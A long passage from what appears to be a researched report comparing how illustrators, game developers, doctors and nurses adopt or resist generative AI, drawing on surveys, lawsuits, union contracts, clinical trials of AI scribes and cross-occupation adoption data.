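Cheaper pictures can also attract new buyers. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines China's leading platform for commissioning art after someone leaked a generator that made anime-style images much cheaper to produce. Orders for anime art grew relative to other genres. Most of the growth came from inexpensive personal orders, such as portraits of buyers' game characters, and much less came from commercial orders. Established artists kept most of the market and gained the most from AI. This is the best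 evidence that image generators can complement illustrators' work, but it comes from the hobby end of the market and from 2022-era tools. Illustrators who live on advertising commissions would have to sell a great many cheap portraits to replace that income.

Illustrators have also changed what they publish. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post illustrations, many showing characters from existing series such as Pokémon. After AI images arrived, artists who drew the series with the most AI pictures cut their uploads more than others did. Artists with more exposure to AI also avoided the tags often used for AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of series. The drop in uploads suggests that competition from AI discourages artists even where no client is involved, though it may not mean less paid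 work, since many people on Pixiv draw for pleasure.

Christos Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, concludes from early data that artistic work has not collapsed, though the industry is starting to reorganize. That is compatible with a 17% fall in posts for one kind of job on freelance platforms, because artistic work covers far more than illustration, and platforms handle many of the small, short jobs that clients can most easily do themselves with an image generator.

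### Refusal as a professional rule

Many illustrators respond to AI by not using it. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 85% never used generative AI in their work, 88% never used it to make images, and 92% strongly disliked it. The researchers checked that respondents recruited online were professionals, but they found respondents through the contacts and social networks of the lead author, who is an illustrator. They acknowledge that people with strong negative views were more likely to take part, so the 85% describes only a committed part of the profession.

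Some parts of the trade now enforce refusal. Conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell their own, and one respondent called getting caught with AI art "a death sentence as an illustrator" and expected art directors to blacklist the offender at once. Like the open-source maintainers' bans, these work because someone, here a convention organizer or art director, decides what gets in. Independent artists' customers often dislike AI too, so refusing it can be good business as well as a matter of principle.

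The respondents were split about evenly among those whose clients or bosses encouraged AI, those whose clients or bosses discouraged it, and those who got neither message. The artists who were discouraged were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Encouragement came mainly from employers. Among translators, by contrast, clients usually push machine drafts on freelancers. The difference is probably because illustration clients who are content with AI output have often left the market already, while publishers that still pay for an illustrator want a picture they can own and defend.

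The rule creates problems for artists who follow it. Viewers accuse them of using AI when they haven't, and one respondent now records the making of most pieces as proof. A third of respondents said clients or employers expected faster work.

### From portfolio protests to the courts

The first large protest took place in December 2022 on ArtStation, a site where artists in games and film show their portfolios to employers. When AI pictures appeared on its front pages, artists filled their portfolios with an image that read "No to AI generated images". The site removed many of these posts but introduced a "NoAI" tag, which marks a picture as off limits for AI training but works only if the companies that collect pictures respect it. DeviantArt, another art site, had released its own generator that November, and after members complained, it made exclusion from AI training the default for their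 work. The protesters won these changes because both sites depended on artists for their content.

Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from researchers at the University of Chicago, are meant to make such refusal harder to ignore. Glaze makes barely noticeable changes to an image that mislead a model about the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to teach the model false links, so that it might draw a cat when asked for a dog. Other researchers have found ways to remove much of this protection, and Jiang and colleagues note that there has been little research on how artists use the programs. Some photographers have taken their work down. The Association of Photographers found 46% fewer publicly visible pictures on members' websites, and thinks fear of scraping is the most likely reason.

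Illustrators rely on protests, software and lawsuits partly because most of them have nobody to strike against. A freelancer may sell to thirty clients a year, and the law on jointly setting fees is as uncertain for illustrators as for translators. A strike wouldn't affect the AI companies, which buy nothing from illustrators, or a bakery that makes its own pictures with AI. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38% of respondents worked in a field with organized labor, but only 12% belonged to a union or similar body. However, illustrators often keep the copyright in their pictures and license them to clients, whereas studios usually own their screenwriters' scripts. A copyright owner can sue without a union, and in a class action a few people can sue on behalf of thousands.

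In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In October 2023 the judge, William Orrick, dismissed most of the claims but let the artists amend many of them. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims at that stage because they hadn't registered their works with the US Copyright Office. American law requires registration before a lawsuit, but many illustrators skip it. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims in a revised complaint to go ahead.

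In September 2026 Orrick changed the schedule at the artists' request, and the next decisive hearing is set for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It will cover whether the named artists may represent everyone in their position and whether the judge can settle any issues without a trial. Nearly four years after filing, the artists have won no damages and have no ruling on whether the training was legal, but their case is still pending, which gives the companies a reason to worry about damages.

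A federal judge in California dismissed a Los Angeles 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta, but the artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The suit accused Meta of removing information about who owned the art before using it to train AI.

Film studios, which have far larger legal budgets than illustrators, have also sued Midjourney. The day after Orrick's order, another judge approved an agreed procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data to Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and the other studios. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes Midjourney's attempt to narrow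 the case. If the studios prove that training infringes copyright, illustrators could use the ruling. But any payment for Disney's characters would go to Disney, not to the artists it employed to draw them.

### Campaigns for labels and licenses

Illustrators' associations can lobby without risking an antitrust case, and their members almost all agree on training consent. In the 2026 survey, 98% of British illustrators thought AI companies should need permission to train on copyrighted pictures, and about as many wanted labels on AI content. They also wanted payment and more openness about training data. The near-unanimity on permission is not surprising, since respondents gave up nothing by supporting it, but few professions agree this closely on anything about AI.

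On January 29, 2026, the Association of Illustrators and four other British creators' organizations launched a report, *Brave New World?*, which drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* shows illustrators demonstrating in London to mark the launch. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) lists the performers' union Equity as a partner, along with societies for authors and musicians, so illustrators took part alongside at least one group that can bargain collectively.

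Campaigners have won political support but not the rules they asked for. British unions called for an opt-in system, under which companies could train AI only on work whose owners had agreed. The House of Lords broadly supported some of the unions' ideas during debates on a data bill, according to a parliamentary briefing by the research project CREAATIF. The House of Commons rejected the Lords' amendments on AI and copyright, and the bill became law in June 2025 without them. The Association of Illustrators was still gathering evidence to present to the government when it recruited for its 2026 survey.

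### Artists and programmers in the games industry

Game studios employ artists and programmers on the same projects, so they are a useful place to compare the two. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large annual industry event, surveyed over 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) and asked what effect generative AI was having on the industry.

| Role | Effect is negative |
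|---|---|
| Visual and technical artists | 64% |
| Game designers and writers | 63% |
| Programmers | 59% |
| All respondents | 52% |

Artists were the most negative group, but only slightly. Judging by their shares of the sample, about 370 artists and 390 programmers took part, and a five-point gap between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. If image generators threaten artists far more than coding assistants threaten programmers, the gap should be wider.

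The wording may explain this, since Stack Overflow asked respondents for their view of AI tools (62% were favorable in 2026), while GDC asked about AI's effect on their whole industry. A game programmer may like a coding assistant and still think AI is hurting games because he has seen colleagues in the art department lose work. Hard times in the industry may also make people gloomier. Over a quarter of GDC's respondents had lost a job in the previous two years, although only about 6% of those who had experienced layoffs said their company had blamed automation or AI. The overall negative share was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, but GDC changed its survey for 2026 and warns against close comparison with earlier years.

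How people use AI differs much more than their opinions of it. Just over a third of respondents used generative AI at work. Of these, 47% used it for help with code and only 19% to generate assets, meaning the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game. Some used AI but refused to put its output into the game itself, including one solo developer who works on visual art and said that competing without AI was impossible. Players see a game's art but not its code, and some will object to AI-made art.

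Game artists who are employees could bargain over AI as screenwriters did. In GDC's survey, 82% of American respondents supported unions for game workers, but only 10% belonged to an industry-wide union and 2% to one at their company. Membership of an industry-wide union doesn't oblige a studio to negotiate. Only 6% of companies formally require AI and 16% forbid it entirely, but informal pressure can be just as effective as a requirement. A senior artist in Ukraine said, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

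### Illustrators and designers who use AI

Surveys of "creatives" in general suggest much less opposition to AI than Jiang and colleagues found. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports that 58% of the 1,033 creatives Envato surveyed used AI every day. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found that most of nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, Britain and Japan were neither keen adopters nor opponents. Envato and Adobe both sell AI tools to designers, so their respondents probably lean towards AI as much as the artists in Jiang's network lean against it. "Creatives" also includes video editors, web designers and people in marketing, for whom a single image is often a small part of the job.

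The kind of work seems to matter a great deal. A designer who builds a campaign may use a generator to try out a mood, extend a background or remove a stray object, and the client still pays for the finished campaign. An illustrator's fee is mainly for the picture, which a generator would replace. The few artists in Jiang's survey who used AI tended to use it for peripheral tasks. One used ChatGPT to choose keywords for selling on Amazon, another used it to transcribe meetings, and a designer used Photoshop's AI features to extend pictures.

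Here too, people may use AI without approving of it. In a University of Exeter survey of British creative workers, 81% of designers thought AI dulled creativity, compared with 63% of writers and journalists, according to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*. Designers may be more critical because they notice the sameness in AI images, just as translators notice flat sentences that clients would accept.

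Only one in four of Envato's respondents reported any financial benefit from using AI, and over half did not tell clients that they used it. They may expect disclosure to lower their fees, as happened to the translator whose client cut her pay after asking about AI, and an illustrator also risks her reputation. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of creatives used AI, with higher use among those who could "afford to take the risk". If a failed experiment takes up an afternoon, the employer bears the cost for a salaried art director, but a freelance illustrator bears it herself.

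## Doctors and nurses: two responses to AI in the same hospitals

Unlike illustrators and developers, doctors and nurses often share an employer, patients and electronic records. But American doctors have adopted AI with little organized opposition, while nurses' unions have marched, gone on strike and bargained over it.

Both responses can occur in one organization. By April 2025 Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Boston, had offered all its doctors software that drafts their notes, and more than 3,000 clinicians used it routinely, according to Mass General Brigham (2025). *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote* (Kuchno, 2026) reports that the system's nurses rallied outside an AI forum in September 2026, shortly before voting on whether to authorize a strike. They wanted the system to invest in staff, so their complaint was about spending as much as software.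 The hospitals had already planned to extend the note-drafting tools to nurses.

### What doctors use AI for

The best trend data on doctors come from the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* by the American Medical Association, a professional body that lobbies for doctors. The survey covers 1,692 American doctors who responded in January and February.

| Doctors who | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
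|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage from AI for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about it | 30% | 35% | 37% |

The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a higher figure for use, 81%, because it includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The 72% figure is therefore better for comparison with earlier years. Some of the rise may still come from the questionnaire, which listed 17 uses in 2026, up from 15.

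The share of doctors using AI rose by 34 percentage points in three years, but the share who were more excited than concerned about it rose by only 7. Forty percent were equally excited and concerned. Like many developers, many doctors use the tools without being enthusiastic about them.

Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. The most common use is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Doctors also use it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), document visits and billing codes (28%) and summarize patients' charts (28%). Only 17% use AI to help with diagnosis. AI that writes discharge instructions does little to help a hospital employ fewer doctors, so for now AI complements most doctors' work.

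### A trial of software that writes the notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and a third worked as usual.

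The doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. For someone who spends an hour a day on notes, that is less than six minutes. The DAX group's 1.7% reduction could easily be due to chance. But the Nabla group used the software in only 29.5% of visits. If the entire saving came from those visits, and their notes were of ordinary length, Nabla cut the time for each note by about a third. Doctors may also have picked the visits that suited it best.

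The effects on burnout were clearer, though less reliable. On a 10-to-50 questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, doctors with either scribe improved by nearly three points more than the control group. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the margin of error for Nabla narrowly includes no effect. Doctors knew whether they had the software and rated themselves, so some of the gain may come from their expectations. DAX users felt better without having saved a measurable amount of time, much as METR's developers felt faster when they weren't. Correcting a note may also be less tiring than writing one.

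Doctors in the trial reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. They were in a good position to notice them because they had been present when the patient spoke.

A second randomized trial gave similar results. In it, 66 doctors and other senior clinicians started using a scribe in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day and exhaustion also fell, but professional fulfillment did not rise significantly.

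Larger studies of everyday use are less favorable. Mass General Brigham describes a study that compared over 1,800 clinicians who used a scribe with 6,770 who did not. Only 32% of users used the scribe in more than half their visits, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on records outside working hours. Users saw slightly more patients, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician. Hospitals could eventually fill the saved time with more appointments, so that they would gain from it instead of clinicians, but the small increase in revenue suggests that few had done so.

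### Tools that direct the nurse's work

Many of the AI systems that nurses complain about are ones managers use to organize shifts. The most important is the acuity score, an estimate of how ill or fragile each patient is. Software calculates the score from the patient's electronic health record and predicts how many hours of nursing the patient will need. Managers can use the total hours to decide how many nurses to schedule.

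Suppose a ward has 24 patients and the software predicts that each will need 2.5 hours of nursing over a 12-hour shift. That comes to 60 hours, so the manager schedules five nurses. If eight of those patients actually need four hours each, the ward needs 72 hours of nursing, or six nurses. The five nurses on duty then have nearly five patients each instead of four, and their skill can't make up for the missing nurse.

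The error can also reinforce itself, because the score depends on what nurses have entered in the record, and overloaded nurses enter it late. A patient who has deteriorated since noon may therefore still be scored as stable when the manager plans the night shift. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest nurses' union in the United States, calls this a vicious cycle.

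National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to score patient acuity, and 69% of those said the score did not match their own assessment. Where hospitals used software to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the prediction to reflect their judgment. About 12% received computer-generated handoffs, the reports one nurse gives the next at a change of shift, and nearly half of those nurses said the reports differed from their own assessment. A union officer in Michigan had seen handoffs that omitted a patient's Covid infection.

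The respondents were volunteers from a union that was campaigning against the technology, so the percentages probably overstate how often the software is wrong. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the nurse was right. Whether a nurse can change a score is a simpler factual question, which hospitals could settle by publishing how their systems work.

Hospitals can also use AI to move nursing away from the bedside. Cameras and sensors let one person watch many rooms remotely, and employers can measure every call that nurses take on telephone advice lines. Advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, say that AI and surveillance are harming their jobs and patient care (Johnson, 2026, *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs*).

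Many scoring systems are older predictive software, while AI scribes use newer language models. Doctors and nurses therefore often encounter different products even in the same hospital, which makes the comparison between them less controlled.

Surveys of AI use can miss the difference between nurses using AI themselves and managers using it to run their wards. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a 2026 survey report on the website Nurse.org, found that 25% of nurses used AI tools at work, about a third of the doctors' rate. But a nurse whose manager runs the ward on AI acuity scores might reasonably answer that she doesn't use AI. Only 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care, while 39% were unsure.

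### Strikes and contract clauses

NNU was protesting about AI well before AI became an issue in the 2026 strikes. Its director told a Senate forum that nurses in acute care hospitals were already experiencing the technology's effects (Castillo 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). In April 2024 hundreds of nurses protested outside a Kaiser hospital in San Francisco, and nearly 100 gathered in Nashville, partly over AI at HCA Healthcare, the country's largest health system (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*). The union then called for a pause on healthcare AI, and in January 2025 it organized marches across the country. It wants hospitals to show that a tool is safe and equitable before they use it (Fierce Healthcare, *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*).

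The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) turned similar concerns into contract language. On January 12, 2026, its members went on strike at three large New York hospital systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. About 15,000 nurses took part, and the strike lasted 41 days, the longest by nurses in the city's history, according to Penman-Lomeli (2026). Staffing and workplace safety were the main issues, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also listed limits on AI among the demands. The contracts raised pay by more than 12% over three years (Fortune, 2026), and NYSNA says they included safeguards against AI for the first time.

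| Hospitals | AI terms |
|---|---|
| Montefiore | Nurses may use their clinical judgment to override AI decisions about care |
| Mount Sinai | The hospital will notify the union before introducing technology that affects nursing |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | Nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation may use their own judgment; if AI directly reduces staff, the two sides will discuss ways to avoid it |
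| Four safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients | Language meant to ensure that patients always have a real nurse at the bedside |

The Montefiore and Mount Sinai terms come from Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026), and the safety-net terms from NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract*. The safety-net hospitals settled first, without the long strike.

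Most of these clauses protect nurses' judgment better than their jobs. World Socialist Web Site (2026), a socialist outlet hostile to the union's leaders, quotes the NewYork-Presbyterian wording, under which the parties "will meet and discuss, in good faith" if AI "directly causes" a cut in staff. Its criticism is fair on this point, because a hospital that loses nurses to a reorganization can deny that AI was the direct cause, and even if it admits this, it only has to discuss the cut with the union.

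Within months, in July, Montefiore moved to eliminate 12 nursing positions in the Bronx, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, reported in December that the nurses had lost their jobs to an AI program run by an outside company. Twelve jobs are few compared with the roughly 10,500 nurses whom the Montefiore and Mount Sinai contracts cover, but a right to override AI decisions does not help nurses who have been laid off.

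Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won their first contract protections on AI in the fall of 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

### Control, liability and licenses

The clearest difference between the two professions is that doctors have more control over whether they use AI. Doctors in the scribe trial ignored the software in about two-thirds of visits, apparently without consequence. A nurse can't decline an acuity score, because her manager uses it to set staffing whether or not she agrees with it. A right not to use AI, like the one screenwriters won for text generators, would therefore not help her much. She would need a say in how managers use the score, which most of the New York clauses don't give her.

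The effort of checking AI output, by contrast, does not distinguish the two professions very well. A doctor can compare a draft note with the visit she has just finished, and a nurse can compare a score with the patient in front of her. Both can often spot an error easily, but many nurses can only report it, whereas the doctor can correct it.

Liability partly explains why doctors keep this control. The doctor who signs a note is responsible for its contents, and the American Medical Association found that doctors ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would make them trust and adopt AI. Liability makes doctors cautious, but it also gives them influence, because a hospital that needs a doctor's signature has a reason to choose tools the doctor will sign for. Nurses are also accountable for their care, including on shifts when software underestimated the workload.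 The override clauses at least give them a contractual basis for rejecting a recommendation they think is dangerous.

State licensing laws protect both titles, so a hospital can't present software as a physician or a registered nurse. But the laws protect doctors' work more fully, because diagnosing and prescribing generally require a licensed clinician's decision. Most states don't set the number of nurses on a ward, though California does. A hospital can therefore use software for monitoring, phone calls or handoffs and schedule fewer nurses, without giving the software a protected title. The safety-net hospitals' promise of a real nurse at the bedside is meant to prevent this by contract.

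Unions affect how visible the opposition is. NNU alone has about 225,000 members, and a nurses' union can strike at a hospital. The American Medical Association does not bargain with employers, and 23% of the doctors it surveyed own all or part of their practice, so they have no employer to bargain with. More doctors have joined unions in recent years, especially during training, but doctors still tend to raise complaints about software individually or through a hospital committee.

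Counting strikes would therefore exaggerate the difference in attitudes, but the surveys suggest that a real difference remains. In the Nurse.org survey, which did not come from a union, 22% of nurses trusted AI for safe care, while 76% of doctors saw an advantage for patients, though the questions differed. Only 19% of the nurses believed that nurses had a real say in choosing AI tools. Among doctors, 85% wanted to be consulted about adoption or responsible for it, but the association did not report how many were.

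### Doctors who object and nurses who welcome AI

Many doctors share the nurses' worries. Patient privacy was the only area where the association found that more doctors expected AI to do harm than to help. Seventy percent were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, and 28% were concerned about losing their own, including 35% of doctors in their first ten years of practice. A study of colonoscopists who had grown used to AI gives some support to the fear of losing skills.

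Doctors are also subject to some AI that others control. Insurers can use algorithms to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and doctors can't switch these off, just as nurses can't switch off acuity scores. Rules for insurers ranked only fifth of the seven regulatory measures, but that question was about what would make doctors adopt AI, so the ranking is a poor measure of how much they resent insurers' use of it.

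Nurses' unions do not reject technology in general. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* supports tools that "complement bedside skills". Fox's *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI* reports that some nurses see AI as a way to reduce paperwork and monitor patients better, and Becker's Hospital Review's *To build trust in AI, involve nurses early, leaders say* reports that others build AI products themselves. A nurse with her own AI scribe might like it for the same reasons a doctor does.

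The evidence is mixed on what would persuade the rest. Among the nurses in the Nurse.org survey who used AI, 60% said their employer had not trained them adequately. But in *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, a survey analysis from the consulting firm McKinsey, Berlin and Murphy (2026) concluded that lack of training was not the main barrier. Nurses wanted evidence that the tools were safe in practice and clarity about who was accountable, similar to what doctors asked for.

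Nurses' main stated objection to AI seems to be patient safety rather than fear for their jobs. In *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025), by the medical staffing company AMN Healthcare, 45% of nurses familiar with AI named patient safety among their three biggest concerns, which ranked it first, while 26% named job replacement, which ranked seventh. But nurses worried about their jobs might still mention patient safety first, because it is the argument most likely to win public support. Understaffing also harms both nurses and patients, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart.

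### When AI diagnoses better than doctors

Recent results make it harder to sustain one possible explanation for why doctors accept AI, that it is still worse than they are at the work they value most. Microsoft published a study in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which questions to ask or tests to order. The researchers gave it 304 very difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, releasing information as the system requested it.

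| Case set | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) repeats an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals would send the hardest cases to specialists or teams. A simulation also can't show whether patients would do better, which Microsoft plans to study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

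In an earlier experiment, researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School gave an OpenAI model the real records of the hospital's emergency patients at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). It was a preview version of o1, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and was already old when the study appeared in April 2026.

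The doctors' survey predates both publications and mostly measured acceptance of tools for paperwork, where nobody's diagnostic skill was at stake, so it can't settle how doctors will respond to AI that diagnoses better than they do. Doctors named diagnostic ability as one of the areas where they expected the most benefit from AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted it to remain worse than them at diagnosis. But they were less comfortable with patients using it without them. Forty percent would never or rarely want patients to ask AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment plan, compared with 17% for questions about medications. Either concern for patients' safety or reluctance to be second-guessed could explain this.

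Even as AI gets better at diagnosis, it cannot replace clinicians while hospitals need a licensed one to act on the result. But it could change which clinicians do the work. With diagnostic software, a hospital might have a nurse practitioner, who has advanced training and can prescribe, handle cases it used to send to a doctor. The doctor would then have a reason to object to the tool that raised the nurse practitioner's standing.

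Hospitals could also keep the doctors but take away their discretion. Managers might require doctors to consult the diagnostic system on every admission, or to explain in writing each time they overrule it. Many of the doctors who now leave the scribe off for most visits would find a mandatory tool very different, and might start asking for the override clause that the Montefiore nurses won.

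## What surveys across many occupations show

A survey of thousands of workers can help separate the effects of pay, training and authority, because it includes people with different education in the same job and people with similar education at different employers. Comparing doctors with nurses can't separate these effects.

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared when they compared people with similar education in similar industries and occupations, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The politics of using AI* (2026). Democrats were more likely to hold jobs where AI is useful, which explains the gap without a difference in attitude.

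### Counting the people who use AI

The large surveys disagree about how many people use AI at work, mostly because they asked different people different questions.

*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) draws on a survey of workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to ChatGPT, including software developers, journalists, teachers and accountants. The researchers worked with Denmark's statistics office to invite 100,000 workers, and about 18,000 completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024. The researchers then linked the answers to official records of pay and education. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024.

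Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. Gallup tracks AI use among a random sample of employees of American organizations.

| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, 11 Danish occupations | Late 2023 to early 2024 | Ever used ChatGPT for work | 41% |
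| Same survey | Same | Used it for work in the past two weeks | 29% |
| Henseke, 35 European countries | 2024 | Uses AI such as ChatGPT at work | 12% |
| Hartley and colleagues, United States | Late 2025 | Uses generative AI for the job | Mid-to-high 30s |
| Gallup, United States | August 2026 | Uses AI a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Same survey | Same | A few times a week or more | 32% |
| Same survey | Same | Daily | 16% |

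The Danish figure is high because it covers only exposed occupations. Survey wording affects the figures just as much. Henseke cites a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in a year. That phrase probably covers much more than chatbots. *Who uses generative AI?*, a paper from the EU agency Eurofound, gives a figure of 32.7% for the EU in 2025, which covers use for any purpose. Using the same official statistics, Henseke estimates that about 15% of working-age Europeans used generative AI for work.

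The American surveys also disagree about growth. Hartley and colleagues found that use rose to about 30% in early 2025 and then leveled off in the mid-to-high 30s. They copied their main question from an earlier US survey by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, which, according to Henseke, found 43% use by early 2026. Gallup's broadest measure was about half in February 2026 and 53% in August. The plateau may therefore be specific to one survey panel or a pause that has since ended, so it is weak evidence that AI use at work has peaked.

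### Who uses AI at work

Exposure is the strongest predictor of AI use. Henseke measured an occupation's exposure by how many of its jobs language models could speed up substantially. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. About half of the link between exposure and use remained after Henseke allowed for education, computer use, industry and type of workplace. Within the same occupation, graduates were more likely to turn exposure into use, as were people whose work involved solving problems and making difficult decisions. But exposure does not predict approval, since developers and illustrators are both highly exposed and feel very differently about the tools.

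Danish women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Among coworkers in the same workplace with similar tasks, the gap was still 12 points. In Henseke's data, the gender gap was widest in the jobs most exposed to AI. Most nurses are women, so part of the difference between nurses' and doctors' use of AI could come from this gap rather than from their work. Bick and colleagues found much smaller differences between men and women by late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

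Danish users also earned slightly more than their colleagues before ChatGPT existed, so higher pay among AI users is not by itself evidence that AI raised their pay.

### Why people who could use AI don't

Some workers told Humlum and Vestergaard that ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but that they did not plan to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Asked what held them back, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9% mentioned a fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Many accounts of these results leave out that the question went only to this group. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* gives slightly different figures of 40%, 35% and 10% for the same study.

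Barriers varied widely by occupation. Among workers who saw large time savings, 82% of financial advisers faced some barrier, compared with 35% of software developers. Employers' restrictions most affected people who handled sensitive information, such as lawyers. Journalists and teachers resisted because ChatGPT made their work less enjoyable. Customer service workers did cite fears of replacement or dependence, although these fears were uncommon on average.

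The low figure is also weaker evidence about collective resistance than it seems. Fear of replacement is a poor reason for one person to avoid a tool, because the employer can still use it and a worker who refuses may look easier to replace, but it is a much better reason to vote for a contract clause.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they showed a random group of workers experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own tasks. Two weeks later, those workers were still more optimistic about the savings, but they did not use ChatGPT any more than the others. Ignorance of the benefits was not the main obstacle, although two weeks is a short time to change habits, particularly for someone whose employer forbids the tool.

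By 2026 many employers supplied AI tools, and Gallup could ask why people didn't use them. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) reports on Gallup's February survey of 23,717 US employees. The reasons for not using AI come from employees whose organizations made it available.

| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
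| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Privacy worries were nearly as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they don't explain why some people never start using AI. Ethical objections and doubts about usefulness differed much more between the two groups. Gallup did not establish which ethical objections people had. An illustrator might object that AI companies copied her pictures, while an accountant might object to the energy that data centers use.

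A quarter of the infrequent users were ethically opposed to a tool they used anyway. This is one of the few large-sample measurements of adoption without acceptance, which is also the position of many translators and of the Ukrainian game artist who feared losing his job. The figure for daily users would probably be useful too, but Kemp's comparison doesn't include them.

The Danish survey found that employers were a main obstacle to AI use, while Gallup's pointed to personal objections. Much of this difference comes from the samples. Gallup's comparison excludes people whose employers hadn't made AI available, and the Danish question excluded people who saw little benefit in ChatGPT, so each left out many people who would have given the other survey's main answer.

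Manager support was still linked to AI use in 2026. Where AI was available, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. Gallup interprets this support as encouragement, but an employee whose manager tracks AI use might also agree that the manager "supports" it, and keen users may be quicker to notice support.

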